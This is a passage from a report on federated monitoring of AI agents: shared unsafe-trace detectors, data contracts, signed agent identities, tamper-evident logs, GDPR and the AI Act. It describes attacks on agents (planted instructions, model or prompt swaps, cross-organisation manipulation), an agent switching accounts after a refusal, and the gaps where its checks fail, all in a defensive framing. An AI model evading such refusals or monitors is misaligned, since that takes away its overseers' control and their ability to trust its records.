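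Performance figures contain far less information than model updates. A hospital can also disconnect from the network while the models run, so it knows exactly what information will leave. Every site receives a copy of the model, which creates a new risk for the model's developer. According to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026), MedPerf has also been able to run on Google's cloud since August 2026, in protected hardware that hides both the model's code and the patient data.

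The users complained mostly about practical problems. They found the documentation thin, and sparse error logs made faults hard to trace. MedPerf also gave administrators so little information about each dataset that they had to inspect every pairing of model and dataset by hand before approving it.

The same competition compared ways of combining model updates, but Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, describe that part as a simulation. Testing finished models at real sites is easier than training across them. However, MLCommons reports that MedPerf is also supporting training across sites, in a large federated learning study of treated brain tumours.

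MedPerf's published tests are benchmarks, not continuous monitoring, but a federation of agent operators could borrow the design. Each operator would run a new detector on its own labelled traces and report the share of unsafe traces it caught and the share of safe traces it flagged. This would expose a detector that performs well overall but fails at one operator, such as a law office. Small operators would have to be careful about how they report results, because "2 of 10 caught" also discloses that the operator had ten unsafe traces.

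### Agreeing on what a trace means

Common formats are not enough to make records comparable. Suppose one operator's software writes "denied" when an agent lacks permission, and another's writes "denied" when a server is busy. Both logs could follow the same format, but only the first operator's entry would suggest that an agent had tried to do something it shouldn't.

*FedReady* (Xu, Roth and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents for much of the work of reconciling differences between sites' data. For each new task, one agent drafts a data contract, which fixes the required fields and their meanings. Another agent at each site reads the local documentation and writes a program that converts the site's data. Ordinary software, not an agent, then runs the program on up to eight real records and decides whether to admit the site.

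The system assessed 39 simulated collections of eye images for four tasks. From the sites' descriptions of their data, just under 50 combinations of site and task looked suitable. Checks on the data itself ruled out 17 of them and kept every combination that was suitable. In a second test, on ten groups of patients, the system prepared seven for analysis and held back three whose records didn't support the outcome under study. Operators acting in good faith could also describe their traces in ways that make unsuitable data look suitable, so a federation should test each member's converted data before training on it.

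All the sites were public datasets on one computer, and the researchers did not measure how much labour the system saved. The agents that wrote the conversion programs ran on a hosted AI service, which had access to excerpts of the local records. If those records were agent traces, this would send private text to an outside company, so operators would need to run the conversion agents on their own servers.

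Organisations have to agree on a definition of "unsafe" before they can put it in a contract. AILuminate is a useful precedent because MLCommons working groups wrote its hazard categories and violation criteria. Those criteria apply to a model's answers, but a standard for agents would also have to cover sequences of actions. For instance, it would have to state whether an agent may switch accounts after a refusal, and who can permit it. The accounting firm and the law office could find where they disagree by labelling the same hundred invented traces before they train anything.

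### Verifying agents and their logs

A shared record should also show which agent acted and what software it was running. Nguyen and Husain's trust system attaches this information to an agent's identity, using draft IETF token formats. The agent's organisation signs a list of the agent's approved model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions). When the agent contacts another organisation, it also presents a signed report of what it is running now, and the receiver compares the report with the list. Such records would help with monitoring because a detector may lose accuracy when an operator changes its agents' underlying model.

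Nguyen and Husain simulated 14 kinds of attack with five language models. The table shows how often the attacks failed.

| Attack | Without checks | With all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| An agent repeats a transaction it has already processed | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation gets another's agent to change its records | 15% | 71% |
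| Hidden instructions in a document | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| Average of all 14 | 43% | 84% |

Checks before an agent starts work, such as comparing its model and system prompt with the approved versions, stopped nearly every attack they were meant to stop. The rules for individual tool calls worked less well because each applies only to calls of a certain form, and some models made the forbidden change another way. None of the checks helps against planted instructions, the attack used in FGLGuard's live test, so the system could complement a detector but not replace one. The average of 84% depends heavily on the choice of attacks, most of which target something the system checks. The researchers also inferred some results for three of the attacks instead of testing them. On the other 11, the average rose from 40% to 80%.

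The checks added only about 174 microseconds per request, and normal tasks succeeded about as often with them as without. However, the attack tests involved only two organisations, both simulated in one program. In real use, each agent's host would report what the agent is running, so a host under an attacker's control could send a false report.

The system also keeps a log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing or removing an entry in the middle breaks the chain. This would catch an employee who tampers with the log, but the organisation holds the signing key and could rebuild the chain without the embarrassing entries. Members could prevent this by giving one another their latest fingerprint every day.

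To protect privacy, the log stores only fingerprints of the text that agents pass to their tools. An auditor can use them to confirm that a trace is genuine, but nobody can train a detector on them, so operators would still need to keep the full traces.

In a more general proposal from 2026, Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations govern under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. With each step, an organisation can control less on its own. The accounting firm can switch off its own agent but not a supplier's, so an agreement between them should state who may suspend an agent and how quickly.

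*Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (Pesare, Hose and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents working with different kinds of sensitive data never communicate directly. Each agent sends a coordinator only what the task requires, in coarse form, such as an income range instead of an exact income. The paper illustrates this with a medical scenario. Operators could similarly report "1 to 5 incidents" instead of "5". Without added noise, however, a move to the next range would still reveal at least one more incident.

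### Are updates and models personal data?

In the EU, a platform's legal obligations depend heavily on whether an update or a finished detector counts as personal data. *Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, says organisations should not assume either is anonymous. For each system, they have to ask whether somebody could extract information about a person whose data was used in training.

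In its June 2025 briefing, the EDPS considered reconstruction from updates difficult and, in most cases, perhaps impossible. SOMP, TIGER and the November 2026 attack have since recovered text from updates in experiments. The briefing recommends determining the risk when a system is first set up, but operators would be wise to repeat the assessment whenever a much stronger attack appears.

Keeping traces within each organisation doesn't remove the need for a legal basis, because training on them is already a use of personal data. If the accounting firm may not use the dental patients' records to train a detector for other companies, federating the training does not make that use lawful. Federating helps with data minimisation, the principle of using no more personal data than necessary, because other organisations never receive the records. A single break-in is also very unlikely to expose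 all the training data.

### When a member leaves

If the law office leaves the federation, it can take its traces with it, but they have already influenced the detector. Kale requires a federation to decide before training how to handle this, and describes four approaches.

| Approach | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain from a version saved before the member joined | Removes its influence completely | Repeats every later round and uses more of the other members' privacy budget |
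| Adjust the existing model, known as approximate unlearning | Reduces its influence | The remaining influence is hard to measure |
| Rely on differential privacy for whole organisations | Limits its influence from the start | May not satisfy a legal duty to delete |
| Agree in advance that past contributions stay | Leaves released models unchanged | The member has to accept this before joining |

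Retraining is realistic for a small detector. If the law office joined in round 10 of 40, the others would have to repeat 31 rounds, which would take only a few minutes with a network like FGLGuard's. Fine-tuning a large language model again could take hours or days. If the others train with differential privacy, repeating the 31 rounds also raises their epsilon by at least a third, because they will have taken part in 71 noisy rounds instead of 40.

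The registry needs to keep old versions of the detector and a record of whose updates went into each. Kale's example settings keep audit logs for only a year, so the logs might be gone by the time a member leaves. The remaining members would also have to stop using their copies of the old detector, and nobody could easily verify that they had.

Requests from individuals are harder to settle by contract. If Rosa Lindqvist asks the accounting firm to erase her data, the firm can delete her traces. If the detector also counts as her personal data, she may have a claim against every operator that holds a copy, and an agreement among the operators probably can't waive her rights.

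### Monitoring duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data about how their systems perform in use, a duty called post-market monitoring. Customers who use the systems hold much of this data. Federated counts could give a provider part of what it needs without access to customers' traces. But the Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, and they can't get the details of an individual case from a noisy total.
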